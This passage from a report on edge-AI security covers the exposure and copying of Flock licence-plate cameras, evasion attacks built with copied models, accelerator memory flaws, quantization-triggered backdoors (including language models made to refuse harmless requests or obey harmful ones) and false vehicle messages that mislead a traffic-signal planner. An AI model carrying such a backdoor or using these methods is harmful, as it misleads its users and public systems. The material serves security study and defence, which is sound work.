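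Castaldo blames a mobile phone carrier, which in 2025 moved a small number of Condors from the private network that Flock's devices normally use to the public one, exposing a diagnostic page meant for technicians. Flock and the carrier fixed the mistake, and Flock then added a login to the page and a system to detect similar changes. Castaldo denies that anyone could control the cameras or delete or alter recordings, and says a visitor to the page could have seen only what a person standing in the same public place would see.

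The last point is weak, because a person standing in a playground cannot see the previous 30 days there or what is happening at 59 other places. The disagreement about control is harder to resolve. 404 Media reports that visitors could change settings, and Castaldo may mean only that they could not steer the camera or tamper with its footage. The disagreement matters for the AI because somebody who can change a camera's settings might be able to spoil its model's input without touching the model.

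As van Pelt points out, the carrier's configuration was the only barrier, and the carrier's own staff were always inside it. The unauthenticated interface that Gaines found has the same weakness. Leaving out a password is safe only while strangers cannot reach the network, and here another company exposed the network, apparently by accident.

### A camera copied

In September 2026 a group called stegan0gram took down a Flock camera mounted above a road and copied nearly everything stored on it. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a non-profit that publishes leaked data. The non-profit passed them to the magazine WIRED, which analysed them with 404 Media.

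Flock had long told its customers that such a theft would yield little. In an FAQ on the website of Westfield, Indiana, Flock says that footage is encrypted "throughout its entire lifecycle" and that the camera removes it after upload. The May 2025 alert went further, saying that even someone with physical access to a camera could not get at footage.

The camera encrypted only part of its storage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that one of the unencrypted areas contained a key that unlocked another area, which held much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage remained locked, and the group did not break into Flock's cloud.

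TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips lasted one or two seconds each and had no sound. Separate logs, covering about 21 days, recorded 50,200 vehicles and roughly 1.6 million images. The logs also contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full, even though the camera supposedly kept images only briefly.

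A camera on a pole needs a key stored on the device because, after a power cut, it has to restart and read its own storage with nobody there to type a password. A chip that releases the key only under certain conditions can supply it fairly safely. If the key is in an ordinary file, anyone who finds the file can decrypt the data.

### Using the copied models

The storage also held the detection models. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED ran them on test footage, and they detected a person in an ordinary selfie. The software found people in 11 of the recovered clips, all of them on motorcycles. It sometimes mistook bumper stickers and other graphics for plates, and in one clip it cropped an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. The journalists found no sign that the camera used facial recognition.

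Since journalists could do this, an attacker probably could too, and a private copy of the model makes an evasion attack much easier to prepare. A detection model gives each object a confidence score. With the model's internal numbers, an attacker can calculate which small changes to a picture would lower the score for "licence plate", make them, and repeat this thousands of times on a home computer. Without a copy, the attacker would have to drive past a real camera after each change and would usually not learn what it had detected.

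It would still be difficult to hide a plate this way. A pattern that works on a screen also has to work on a dirty car, at various distances, in daylight and at night. It has to work in nearly all of the 28 or so photographs, because a few good ones are enough to read the plate. If the original images also go to the servers, the attacker may have to fool a model that nobody has copied. Mistakes like the flag patch do not help the attacker, because an extra crop with no plate in it does Flock little harm. No report describes anyone using the copied models to hide a plate.

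### The software on a camera from the street

Distributed Denial of Secrets published the copied files, which let others check them. In *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, Lee (2026) found that the camera ran a 2017 version of Android whose security patches stopped in June 2018, although Flock built this copy in June 2025. Lee thinks the camera is probably vulnerable to several well-known attacks, but had no camera to test them on.

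The copied camera is relevant to the dispute over Gaines's unused device because it had been in service. Flock had updated its software at least as recently as 2025, yet its Android was years out of date. Castaldo could still be right, since a company that writes its own patches may fix individual flaws without changing the official patch date. Only a test on a working camera could show which flaws remain.

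Lee's other main finding is that the software contains a built-in key, which a camera uses to request its credentials from Flock's servers. Lee suspects that an outsider could use the same key to obtain the credentials of any Flock camera, but did not test this because connecting to Flock's servers with leaked credentials is illegal. The camera also stored its credentials in readable form.

If Lee is right, this is the most important discovery of the three episodes for anyone concerned with false data. A shared built-in key is worse than a default password on a crosswalk button, which the owner can at least change. Mounting a camera high on a pole wouldn't prevent others from impersonating it, because a thief who took one camera could pose as a camera in another state. But the servers may make other checks, such as whether a request arrives through Flock's private mobile network, and nobody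 outside the company has established whether they do.

### How Flock's replies hold up

In November 2025 Flock Safety (2025) responded to Gaines's white paper by saying that exploiting the flaws would require both physical access to a device and intimate knowledge of its hardware. That is broadly true of Gaines's work, which used devices on a bench, and of the copied camera, which somebody had to take down. It fits the administrative interface less well, because the official description requires an attacker to be on the local network and doesn't mention touching the camera. The Condor exposure required only a web browser, but Flock made its statement before that exposure became public and was not talking about Condors.

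This reply is too reassuring. An attacker needs only a ladder to reach one of 100,000 cameras beside public roads. Cox reports that people across the United States have torn cameras down, that police have arrested several suspects, and that one police department put up a 3D-printed decoy to catch vandals. Specialist knowledge stops being scarce once somebody publishes it, and stegan0gram said it was releasing its methods so that others could copy them.

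Flock also replied that none of the flaws affects its customers' ability to do their public safety work. Nobody has reported that any of the three episodes caused a missed alert or spoiled an investigation. An intruder who kept restarting a camera would stop it from taking pictures, but losing one camera among thousands would matter little to a police force.

A false record could do more harm. Tom's Hardware mentions a mistyped plate that led to a needless police "ambush" of a car reviewer. That was an honest error, but it suggests what a deliberately false record could do. The second reply is accurate about what has happened so far. Whether it would remain accurate after an attempt by a determined attacker depends largely on the built-in key, which nobody has tested.

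Flock responded in September 2026 that removing the copied camera was illegal. It said it had received no report through its vulnerability disclosure process and had too little detail to assess the claims. Nobody disputes that stegan0gram bypassed the process. Castaldo makes the same complaint about Jordan and the Condor cameras. Publishing an attack before the maker has a chance to respond exposes every other camera of that type, so Flock is entitled to object.

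Gaines's case is different. By Castaldo's own account, Gaines emailed Flock in March 2025 and declined to join its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reports, but the company offered to review the findings anyway. Flock therefore knew about the built-in credentials and the old Android version well before stegan0gram took down its camera. According to *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, from the same campaign website, Have I Been Flocked, Gaines said that Flock had not confirmed a fix for any reported issue.

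*Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), the company's best answer, came a few days after the September statement. It summarises a test by Bishop Fox, an outside security firm with full access to Flock's source code. Bishop Fox found 36 issues, including two critical and seven high-severity ones. Flock had fixed 24 of the 36, including all nine of the most serious, and Bishop Fox had confirmed the repairs.

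In the same post, Flock concedes that a thief could have obtained images from older cameras, which it had denied in its May 2025 alert. It says it has now added Secure Boot to those cameras to prevent this. It also reports that the testers rated the old Android version a medium-severity problem. Flock decided not to replace the hardware and continues to write its own patches. Only customers can download the full report, and the public summary doesn't show which of the 36 issues correspond to Gaines's 51, so outsiders cannot tell how many of Gaines's findings remain open.

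### What nobody has shown

No published account describes anyone altering the model on a Flock camera in service, or sending Flock's servers a false detection while posing as a camera. Gaines worked on his own devices. The people who found the Condor cameras watched video and examined the controls. The stegan0gram group extracted software from a camera but is not reported to have installed any.

Each of these attacks is plausible because published findings supply some of the steps. The unauthenticated interface accepts commands, which might let someone replace a model file. The built-in key might yield credentials, which might be enough to upload a picture. But an attack fails if any step is missing, and several of these steps have never been tried in public.

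An attacker might also be able to affect the models more slowly, through their training data. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* found that Flock pays freelance workers in the Philippines to review and classify footage, which helps train its models. In principle, a false picture from a camera could end up in that footage. The workers would provide some protection because they label what they see, and a fake photograph of a car labelled "car" would do a model little harm. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this either.

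### Per-device keys, attestation and revocation

A new camera has to prove what it is before the servers will issue it credentials. A built-in key lets it do this, and putting the same software, with the same key, on every unit is cheap for the manufacturer. Alternatively, a security chip in each camera can generate its own private key at the factory and never release it. The factory records the matching public key. When the camera first connects, the chip signs a message, and the servers check the signature against the factory's list of public keys.

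One theft would then compromise a single camera instead of potentially the whole fleet. The thief could still make that camera's chip sign messages for as long as the servers accepted them.

Attestation detects a camera whose software someone has changed. As the camera starts, each stage of the software calculates a hash of the next stage and records it in the security chip before handing over control. The servers then send the camera a random number, which prevents replay attacks. The chip signs this number together with the recorded hashes, and the servers compare the hashes with those of the approved software. A camera with an altered detection model fails this check if the hashes cover the model. A laptop posing as a camera also fails, because it has no chip that can sign the answer.

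Secure Boot, which Flock has added, relies on a similar chain of checks, but the camera applies them to itself and refuses to start if one fails. On its own, it does not prove to the servers what the camera is running. It should stop a thief who starts the camera with other software to read the storage, but it does not by itself stop one who removes the memory chip and reads it directly. *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* (Castaldo, 2026) lists this technique, known as chip-off extraction, among the methods that Flock expects its testers to know. Protection against it requires encryption with a key that stays in the security chip, which would also make the models harder to copy.

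Attestation confirms only that a device started with the approved software. If that software is a 2017 version of Android with unpatched security holes, the camera will still pass. An intruder who then gets in through one of those holes may not change anything that the start-up check covers.

Revocation means telling the servers to refuse a key. This is simple if each camera has its own key and somebody knows that a camera is missing. It is harder if all the cameras share one key, because the company must first get a replacement to every camera in the field, and any camera that misses the update loses its connection when the old key stops working.

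An operator cannot easily tell when a camera has been stolen, because these solar-powered cameras also go offline when the battery is flat or the signal is poor. A cautious operator could suspend any camera that drops out unexpectedly until a technician has visited the pole, and could mark whatever it sent around that time as doubtful. Every false alarm would then require a visit, which could mean many visits across 100,000 cameras. Revocation also cannot recover what a thief has already copied, and the files from the stegan0gram camera are now public.

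## Attacks through AI chips and compressed models

Attestation and per-device keys protect a camera only if its hardware keeps each program out of the others' memory. Many edge devices contain a second processor, called an AI accelerator, that can undermine this separation. It is a chip, or part of one, that does a model's repetitive arithmetic faster and with less electricity than the main processor. (Makers often call it an NPU, or neural processing unit, and Google calls its version a TPU.) Engineers also usually compress models to fit on these devices, which makes them different from the models in a data centre. Either the accelerator or the compression could make edge AI easier to attack, even where the network and passwords are secure.

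### How an accelerator becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy has more rights than whoever asks it for something, and uses them without checking whether the asker should have them. One example is a hotel porter with a master key who opens any room a guest names.

Suppose a roadside camera runs two programs. One counts cars, and the other holds the key that identifies the camera to the city. The operating system gives each program its own memory and blocks it from the rest. The accelerator offers a way around that block:

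1. The car-counting program asks the accelerator to run a model on a picture. The request gives the memory address of the picture and the address where the result should go.
2. The accelerator reads and writes memory directly, because passing everything through the operating system would take longer.
3. The accelerator has no record of which program sent the request or which memory that program may use.
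4. If nothing else checks the addresses, the car-counting program can give one that belongs to the other program, or to the operating system itself, and the accelerator will read or overwrite what is there.

In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) looked for this flaw in accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip. They built a tool that combines a large language model with analysis of each accelerator's software, both as written and as it runs. The attack was feasible on six of the seven. By their count, the flaw leaves more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices open to attack.

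(The New Indian Express credits the study to New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. That is probably a mistake, since Purdue University's *Group Members* lists Machiry as an assistant professor at Purdue with a doctorate from Santa Barbara.)

To exploit the chip flaw, an attacker must first run code on the device. In an earlier talk also titled *Speed Kills*, Danduri explains that either a malicious app or a legitimate one under the attacker's control is enough. This is a realistic worry on phones, where people often install apps. Nobody installs apps on a roadside camera, so the attacker needs another way in, such as the unauthenticated interface that Gaines found on Flock's cameras. The flaw could then turn control of one minor program into control of the whole device, including its keys and model. It doesn't help someone who only sends false readings from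 outside.

According to Danduri, the flaw exists because vendors let the app, the operating system and the accelerator share memory to gain speed. All the programs on a device also share one set of address tables for the accelerator, so one app could still reach another's data even if the accelerator were kept out of the operating system's memory. Danduri's remedy is to check each request before the accelerator acts on it, either in the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the accelerator) or by having the accelerator confirm each address with the main processor. Danduri and Machiry tested such a check in a simulator, where it added about 15% to the running time. That delay could be acceptable in a camera that counts cars, but a maker that advertises its chip's speed has a reason to resist it.

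The vendors acknowledged the findings, which received a CVE number, but this does not mean they have fixed the problem. Software updates can fix at least some flaws around accelerators. In May, Intel (2026) released updates for NPU driver flaws that could let a program gain extra rights or stop the device from working properly. Google's June security bulletin listed two EdgeTPU flaws, one rated high and the other critical. According to CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model*, an attacker might use them to get past the isolation between Android and the chip and read data stored there. CertiK found the flaws and sells security services, so it has an interest in presenting them as important, but it also says they do not put every AI device at risk.

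### Storing weights in fewer bits

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and training often stores each one in 32 bits. Quantization replaces them with rounded numbers that need fewer bits, commonly 8. A simple method divides the range up to the largest weight into equal steps and stores every weight as a whole number of steps.

Suppose the largest weight is 1.27. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so each step is 0.01. With 4 bits they run only from −7 to 7, and each step is about 0.18.

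| Original weight | Stored in 8 bits | Value used | Stored in 4 bits | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.270 | 127 | 1.27 | 7 | 1.27 |
| 0.437 | 44 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.094 | 9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 |
| −0.812 | −81 | −0.81 | −4 | −0.73 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changes no weight by more than 0.005, but quantizing to 4 bits nearly doubles the third weight. In return, a model with a million weights shrinks from 4 MB to 1 MB at 8 bits or 0.5 MB at 4 bits. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) points out that most accelerators made for the smallest devices run only quantized models, so these devices often have to use them.

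### Evasion attacks on compressed models

Rounding could help either the attacker or the defender in an evasion attack. If the attacker's change to an input is smaller than half a rounding step, rounding may erase it. But *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that rounding can also amplify the change. Each layer of a quantized network adds a small rounding error to the values it passes on. These errors usually cancel out, but an attacker's change can combine with them and grow from layer to layer until the output is wrong.

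In one careful comparison, compression barely changed how well models withstood attack. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested models that read brain signals and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people, trained each model three times, and attacked the full-size and compressed versions in the same way. One full-size model was right 57.4% of the time on normal signals and 22.8% under attack. Its 8-bit version scored 57.4% and 22.6%, and a version with half of the weights removed, a method called pruning, scored 58.4% and 23.6%. A second type of model was more accurate under attack, at about 42%, and compression again made almost no difference.

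With 70% of its weights pruned, the model scored 26% on normal signals and 24% under attack. Guessing at random among the four movements would score 25%, so the small drop doesn't show that the model can resist the attack.

Rehman and Shafique also measured how well an attack prepared on one version of a model works on another. Attacks calculated on the full-size model were 99.4% as effective against the 8-bit version as attacks calculated on that version, and 96.3% as effective against the half-pruned version. An attacker who can download the original of a compressed model can therefore prepare attacks on it and lose very little effectiveness. The researchers ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for edge devices, and 95–98% of the predictions matched those from their simulation. They altered the signals digitally, after the usual processing, and did not try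 to interfere with the electrodes.

Some earlier studies found that 8-bit models resist certain attacks better than full-size ones. Huckelberry and colleagues suspect that those attacks were unsuited to 8-bit models. A strong evasion attack calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The output of a quantized model, such as an 8-bit one, changes in steps. Between steps the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels, even though a slightly larger change would move the output to the next step.

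To get around this, they fed 50,000 pictures to a quantized model, recorded only the category it gave each one, and trained an ordinary full-precision model to imitate it. The imitation agreed with the original on 82–84% of pictures. They then calculated changes to pictures that fooled the imitation and tried them on the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the original's accuracy fell 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best existing attack that uses the model's confidence scores lowered accuracy by only 19.7 points. Some older attacks that need only the category also succeed often, but take thousands of queries for each picture they alter.

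Against full-precision models, however, the new method did worse than existing attacks. The experiment shows that compression lacks a supposed advantage, but not that compressed models are easier to fool. This is consistent with the brain-signal results, in which Rehman and Shafique attacked a simulated 8-bit model from which they could calculate useful gradients.

The attacker in *Breaking TinyML* needs time alone with the device, because the pictures go straight into its circuits in place of the camera's signal. Sending 50,000 pictures would take at least 28 minutes at 30 a second, the rate the test cameras could supply. The researchers also used pictures from the model's training set, which a maker may keep private. Once the imitation exists, though, the attacker can keep using it. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a licence plate might hide a car from every parking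 detector with the same model, but they tested altered digital pictures, not stickers.

Compression can also affect a defence. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) tested a protected model against four evasion attacks at full precision and again at 16 bits, a mild form of quantization. At one middle setting of the protection, the share of attacks that failed dropped from 58.3% to 55.3%. At the highest settings, the 16-bit model did better than the full-precision one. These differences are small and go in both directions, so a city has little reason to prefer a full-precision model to resist evasion.

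### Backdoors that appear after compression

Compression is a more serious problem when someone has already tampered with the model. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays inactive in the full-size model and appears after quantization. An attacker might publish a model with such a backdoor on a model-sharing website. A customer could test the model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by quantizing it for an edge device.

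The attacker exploits rounding. Suppose a hundred weights are all 0.436. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 raises each to 0.44, a shift of only 0.004. If the model multiplies each weight by an input of 1 and adds the results, the total rises by 0.4, which may be enough to change a decision. In a model that has not been tampered with, the shifts go both ways and mostly cancel. The attacker trains the model so that its answers are normal before rounding and wrong after it.

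*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compares a model built this way with a control that has an ordinary backdoor. At 32 bits, both classified about 83% of normal pictures correctly. The ordinary backdoor already worked on 94.9% of pictures containing its trigger, while the other model was trained to discourage its backdoor from working before quantization. Both backdoors worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits and remained highly effective at 4 bits.

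*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantizing a language model can by itself set off the harmful behaviour, without any trigger in the user's request. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three versions of the attack, in which the compressed model inserts content of the attacker's choice into its responses, refuses harmless requests, or complies with harmful requests that the full-size model refuses.

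An attacker can also add a backdoor to a clean model while compressing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* by choosing which important weights to round up and which to round down. Some legitimate tools also choose the direction of rounding, to preserve accuracy, so an unusual pattern of rounding is not proof of tampering. A city that trains its own model but compresses it with someone else's tool is exposed to this attack.

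Quantization can also defeat scans for ordinary backdoors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) applied five detection methods to two models that contained backdoors. The methods flagged the models in two of ten trials at full precision and in none at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The number of trials was small, and only one of the five methods had worked at full precision, so quantization mainly disabled that one method.

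Testing the exact compressed file that will run on the device is a sensible precaution. It should reveal a model that refuses ordinary requests, but it may miss a backdoor that needs a rare trigger. *ReQOR* proposes a repair that compares the internal calculations of the full-size and compressed models on harmless inputs and corrects the differences. The repair relies on the full-size model behaving properly, so it cannot remove a backdoor that is active in both. Customers who receive only the compressed file cannot make this comparison.

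Testing the model file is not enough if the chip is part of the attack. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the universities of Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between a model and a chip. The attacker changes at most three of the model's neurons, the small units that make up a network, so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears. Two small circuits in the altered chip detect those values and force a wrong answer. The simplest version succeeded every time on four image datasets. Without the altered chip, fewer than 1% of images with a trigger produced a wrong answer. The attacker would need access to the chip's design or manufacture, so almost no one who might tamper with a single roadside cabinet could carry out the attack.

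### Attacks and defences on real devices

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed work published between 2019 and 2025 on models that run on phones and other edge devices. They selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. (Their introduction gives the total as 71, but their selection table adds up to 61.)

| Type of attack | Papers | Example |
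|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 6 | Average success of 66.6% against ten real apps |
| Copying the model | 4 | 16,500 models taken from more than 200,000 Android apps |
| Observing the hardware | 2 | A model's structure worked out from timing records on a mobile graphics chip |
| Tampering | 2 | Hidden behaviour added to the models in 54 of 116 Android apps |
| Finding out about training data | 2 | Up to 92% accuracy at matching activity data to the person it came from |
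| Exhausting the device | 1 | 14–21% more battery use on two Snapdragon phone chips |

Most of this evidence comes from Android apps, which researchers can download by the thousand, and far less of it concerns street equipment. The study that collected 16,500 models also found that the more elaborate methods of copying a model, which use a device's memory or physical signals, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

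Another study in the review measured how much attackers gain from copied models, such as those stegan0gram took from a Flock camera. The researchers took 244 models from phone apps and converted 92.6% of them into a form that allows gradient calculations. Attacks that used these calculations succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for attacks that did not.

Half of the defence papers deal with model theft. A common method is to run the most valuable part of the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the device's other software cannot read. In MirrorNet, for example, most of the model runs outside this area and a small network inside it corrects the results, so a thief who copies the outer part gets a model that works badly.

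Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence paper devoted to evasion, although about a third of the attack papers concern it. This may be partly because their search terms for defences included "trusted execution" and "obfuscation" but not "adversarial training", the practice of training a model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. Defences against theft also help indirectly against evasion by making gradients harder to obtain, but they would not have stopped Huckelberry and colleagues, who needed only the model's answers.

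### Flaws in cloud hardware

Data centres use similar hardware protections, and those can fail too. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors. The New Indian Express reports that the flaw could let a malicious cloud provider read a customer's encrypted memory and forge attestations. AMD has issued patches. The attacker would be the provider or someone who has taken over its machines, so a city that runs its models on its own edge nodes does not face this danger.

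Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an attack on a model's weights. The security firm Eclypsium remotely tampered with the weights on an Nvidia platform in less than a minute, and the model then advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack requires network access to one of the small computers that help run or manage the servers, and it works only if certain protections are off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

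University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports a 2025 attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, a type of chip that also runs AI models. Flipping one bit of one model weight caused a massive loss of accuracy. Quantization appears to make single-flip attacks harder, although *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that it makes bit-flip attacks easier. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the 8-bit example above, one flip changes a weight by at most 1.28. An attacker who can choose several bits to flip may still ruin a compressed model.

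A later attack by Toronto researchers, GPUBreach, goes further and takes over the whole computer through its graphics card, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Flaws like these are especially serious in the cloud, where an attacker may be able to rent space on the same server as the victim. The University of Toronto says the people most at risk from the 2025 attack are those who manage cloud systems, not home or office users. The edge has an advantage here because a device such as a roadside camera normally runs only its owner's software.

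More people have physical access to edge chips than to cloud chips, though edge chips do not seem to be worse designed. In December 2024, researchers at NC State published the first extraction of a model from Google's commercial Edge TPU through a side channel, the physical signals that a chip gives off as it works. Cloud chips leak as well. NC State (2025) reports a flaw in the AI accelerator of some Intel server processors, caused by the way it powers up and down to save energy. But an attacker can take an edge device home and measure it for weeks, which is hard to do with a server in a locked building.

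Repairs are also faster in the cloud. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in newer EPYC processors that might let one program infer another's data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google had by then protected its customers from one another, although they still had to patch and restart their own systems. Huckelberry and colleagues describe firmware updates as difficult or impossible for many small edge devices.

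Updates cannot fix some chip flaws. In spring 2026 the security company Kaspersky disclosed one in the BootROM of several Qualcomm chips, which are used in phones, industrial systems and car components, according to The New Indian Express. The BootROM holds the first instructions a chip runs, and makers normally build it permanently into the silicon, so owners may have to replace the hardware to remove such a flaw.

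## False vehicle messages sent to traffic lights

The owner of a legitimate terminal can feed a system false data without breaking any chip, password or model. Traffic signals are a good place to study this because some set their green times using passing cars' reports of their own position and speed. Here the car is the terminal, and the computer at the junction is the edge node.

### How a junction plans from messages

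A connected vehicle regularly broadcasts a short message by radio giving its identity, position, speed and heading. Other cars can use these messages to warn their drivers of a collision. A roadside unit, a small computer at the junction, can use them to time the traffic lights.

The best-studied controller of this type is the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. In tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, it reduced total delay by 26.6%. (Delay is the time a car loses compared with driving through at the speed limit.) In 2018 Chen, Yin and colleagues, in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, described how it works and how to mislead it. I-SIG goes through four steps each time it plans:

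1. It matches each message to a lane on a stored map and discards any position outside the area of the junction.
2. It estimates how many seconds the car needs to reach the stop line, up to 130. A car already standing in the queue counts as zero.
3. It enters the cars in a table with a row for each second and a column for each of eight movements, such as turning left from the north.
4. It searches for the order and length of green lights that give all these cars together the least delay.

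Engineers wrote this procedure by hand, so it involves no trained model. The signal hardware enforces a minimum and maximum green time for each movement, and the planner never gives conflicting movements a green light at the same time. False messages can therefore waste green time and cause a traffic jam, but they cannot turn the lights green for crossing streams of traffic at once.

If the planner ignored cars without a radio, it might give a long green light to one connected car while thirty older cars waited on the other road. Earlier research found that the method loses much of its benefit unless about 95% of cars have radios, and the US government estimated that reaching this share would take 25 to 30 years even if every new car were required to have one.

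Until then, I-SIG estimates where the unconnected cars are. In each lane, it finds the stopped connected car farthest from the stop line and treats its position as the end of the queue. It then assumes cars fill the lane from there to the line, one every 6.56 metres. This is reasonable when the reports are accurate, since a driver who has stopped 60 metres from a red light has usually stopped behind another car.

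### How one report adds 41 cars

Suppose four cars are waiting in a lane, and the last one, which has a radio, is about 26 metres from the stop line. I-SIG divides 26 by 6.56 and correctly estimates a queue of four cars. An attacker parked at a nearby petrol station then broadcasts a message saying that their car has stopped in the same lane, 295 metres from the stop line. I-SIG divides 295 by 6.56 and estimates a queue of 45.

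Suppose a green light releases one car every two seconds, the longest permitted green is 40 seconds, and ten real cars are waiting on the crossing road.

| | Honest reports | One false report added |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent end of the queue | 26 m | 295 m |
| Estimated queue | 4 cars | 45 cars |
| Green for this lane | 8 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Extra wait on the crossing road | none | 32 seconds per car, 320 in total |

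The planner calculates correctly throughout. After eight seconds the four real cars have gone, but 41 false ones remain in its calculation. Stopping them for one more second would add 41 seconds of delay, while holding the crossing road adds only ten. When the green reaches its limit, the calculation still has 25 cars in the queue. The attacker can repeat the report in the next cycle and waste the green time again.

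### What a signature proves

The attacker in this example sends false data in a correctly signed message. Under the system that the US Department of Transportation designed for connected vehicles, each car receives digital certificates in advance and signs everything it broadcasts, and the roadside unit checks the signature before using the message. Chen and colleagues assume that this system works perfectly and that the attacker uses a real car under its true identity, so stronger authentication would not prevent the attack.

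A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that its contents are true. The radio unit signs whatever position the car's own equipment supplies, so someone who controls that equipment can have any position signed.

Signatures still limit the attacker to reporting one position for one car, whereas one laptop could pose as 41 separate cars if messages were unsigned. The operator can also revoke the car's certificate once somebody discovers the false report. I-SIG undoes much of this protection when it estimates the number of cars that send no messages, because one false report can lead it to count dozens of cars that aren't there.

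### The I-SIG experiment

Chen and colleagues studied an attacker with one car, either the attacker's own or one the attacker has broken into. The attacker can tamper with the car's radio unit or feed it false sensor readings over the car's internal network. The attacker also has an ordinary laptop and has measured the junction's layout and signal timings beforehand. Because the attacker can receive the same broadcasts as the roadside unit, and I-SIG's software is public, the laptop can predict the next signal plan. It can also compare several false messages, with about five seconds to choose the most damaging one.

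The researchers attacked a simulation because causing a traffic jam at a real junction would have been unethical. To make the simulation realistic, they copied the map and signal settings of a real junction, filmed the traffic there from 4 to 5 pm one day in May 2017, and counted the cars in each lane. A commercial traffic simulator then generated similar traffic while the real I-SIG software controlled the lights. They ran three one-hour simulations for each combination of settings, and the attacker tried to interfere every time I-SIG made a plan.

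They varied the share of cars with radios and how far ahead I-SIG planned. By default, it plans two stages ahead, which is one full cycle of the lights. The table shows how much a single attacking car increased total delay.

| Cars with radios | Planning two stages ahead (default) | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
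| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

(These percentages apply to delay, not to journey time. A car that normally takes 30 seconds to cross and loses ten of them to the lights would take about 37 seconds if its delay rose by two thirds.)

The default setting has a weakness that does not depend on silent cars. A two-stage plan gives each movement only one green, and I-SIG gives priority to plans that serve every car. If an attacker falsely reports a car that will arrive very late, the planner extends the greens to let it through, which delays the other traffic.

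I-SIG's developers told the researchers that they chose two stages because the roadside unit has to finish a plan within the shortest green, usually five to seven seconds. Planning two stages took at most 1.2 seconds in 95% of cases, but planning three took more than three seconds, which left too little time for the unit's other work. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020), a later study of attacks on the same system, also attributes the two-stage limit to the roadside unit's computing power. In normal traffic, delay was only 6.5% higher with two stages than with five.

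Limited hardware made this edge system easier to attack by weakening its planning, so one false message could do more harm. This differs from the problem Zhu and colleagues describe, because here the protocol was strong and the sender was authenticated.

A faster computer would solve the problem only if nearly every car had a radio. In mixed traffic, the attacker switches to the false queue described above, and planning five stages ahead made that attack about three times as damaging. A planner that looks further ahead can postpone real cars to serve a larger group of imaginary ones, and repeating the attack can delay the same real cars again and again. Queues in the short left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them. In one simulation this began after about 19 minutes. From then on, 22% of the cars on the worst-affected road needed more than seven minutes for a trip that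 normally took half a minute.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack on the default setting would leave delays 23.4% longer than if the city had never installed I-SIG. They apply the 68.1% increase they found at a generic simulated junction to the delay that remained with I-SIG (73.4% of the original). The two figures come from different roads and traffic, so the result is only a rough guide. It is safer to conclude only that a controller that relies on vehicle reports can perform worse than one that ignores them.

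They propose three defences: planning methods that are harder to mislead in mixed traffic, faster roadside units, and checking messages against sensors that the city controls. They consider the first the most urgent. Their results support that order, since a city that only bought faster roadside units would have moved from the left column of the table to the right.

### After the experiment

The version of I-SIG that Chen and colleagues tested is now historical. In 2018 the US government planned to require radios for vehicle messages in all new light vehicles, and Tampa, Florida, was installing I-SIG as part of a national pilot programme. In 2020 the US communications regulator reassigned more than half of the radio band reserved for these messages, and in 2023 the government withdrew the proposed requirement.

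The weakness remains even though the programme has ended. Without a requirement to fit radios, the share of cars that have them will stay low for longer, and I-SIG has to estimate most when traffic includes cars without radios. The US has also moved from the original radio technology to one based on mobile networks, but Shen, Wan and colleagues note in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* that cars can send the same standard message over either. The change of radio therefore does not stop a car from reporting a false position.

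### The Dutch traffic lights

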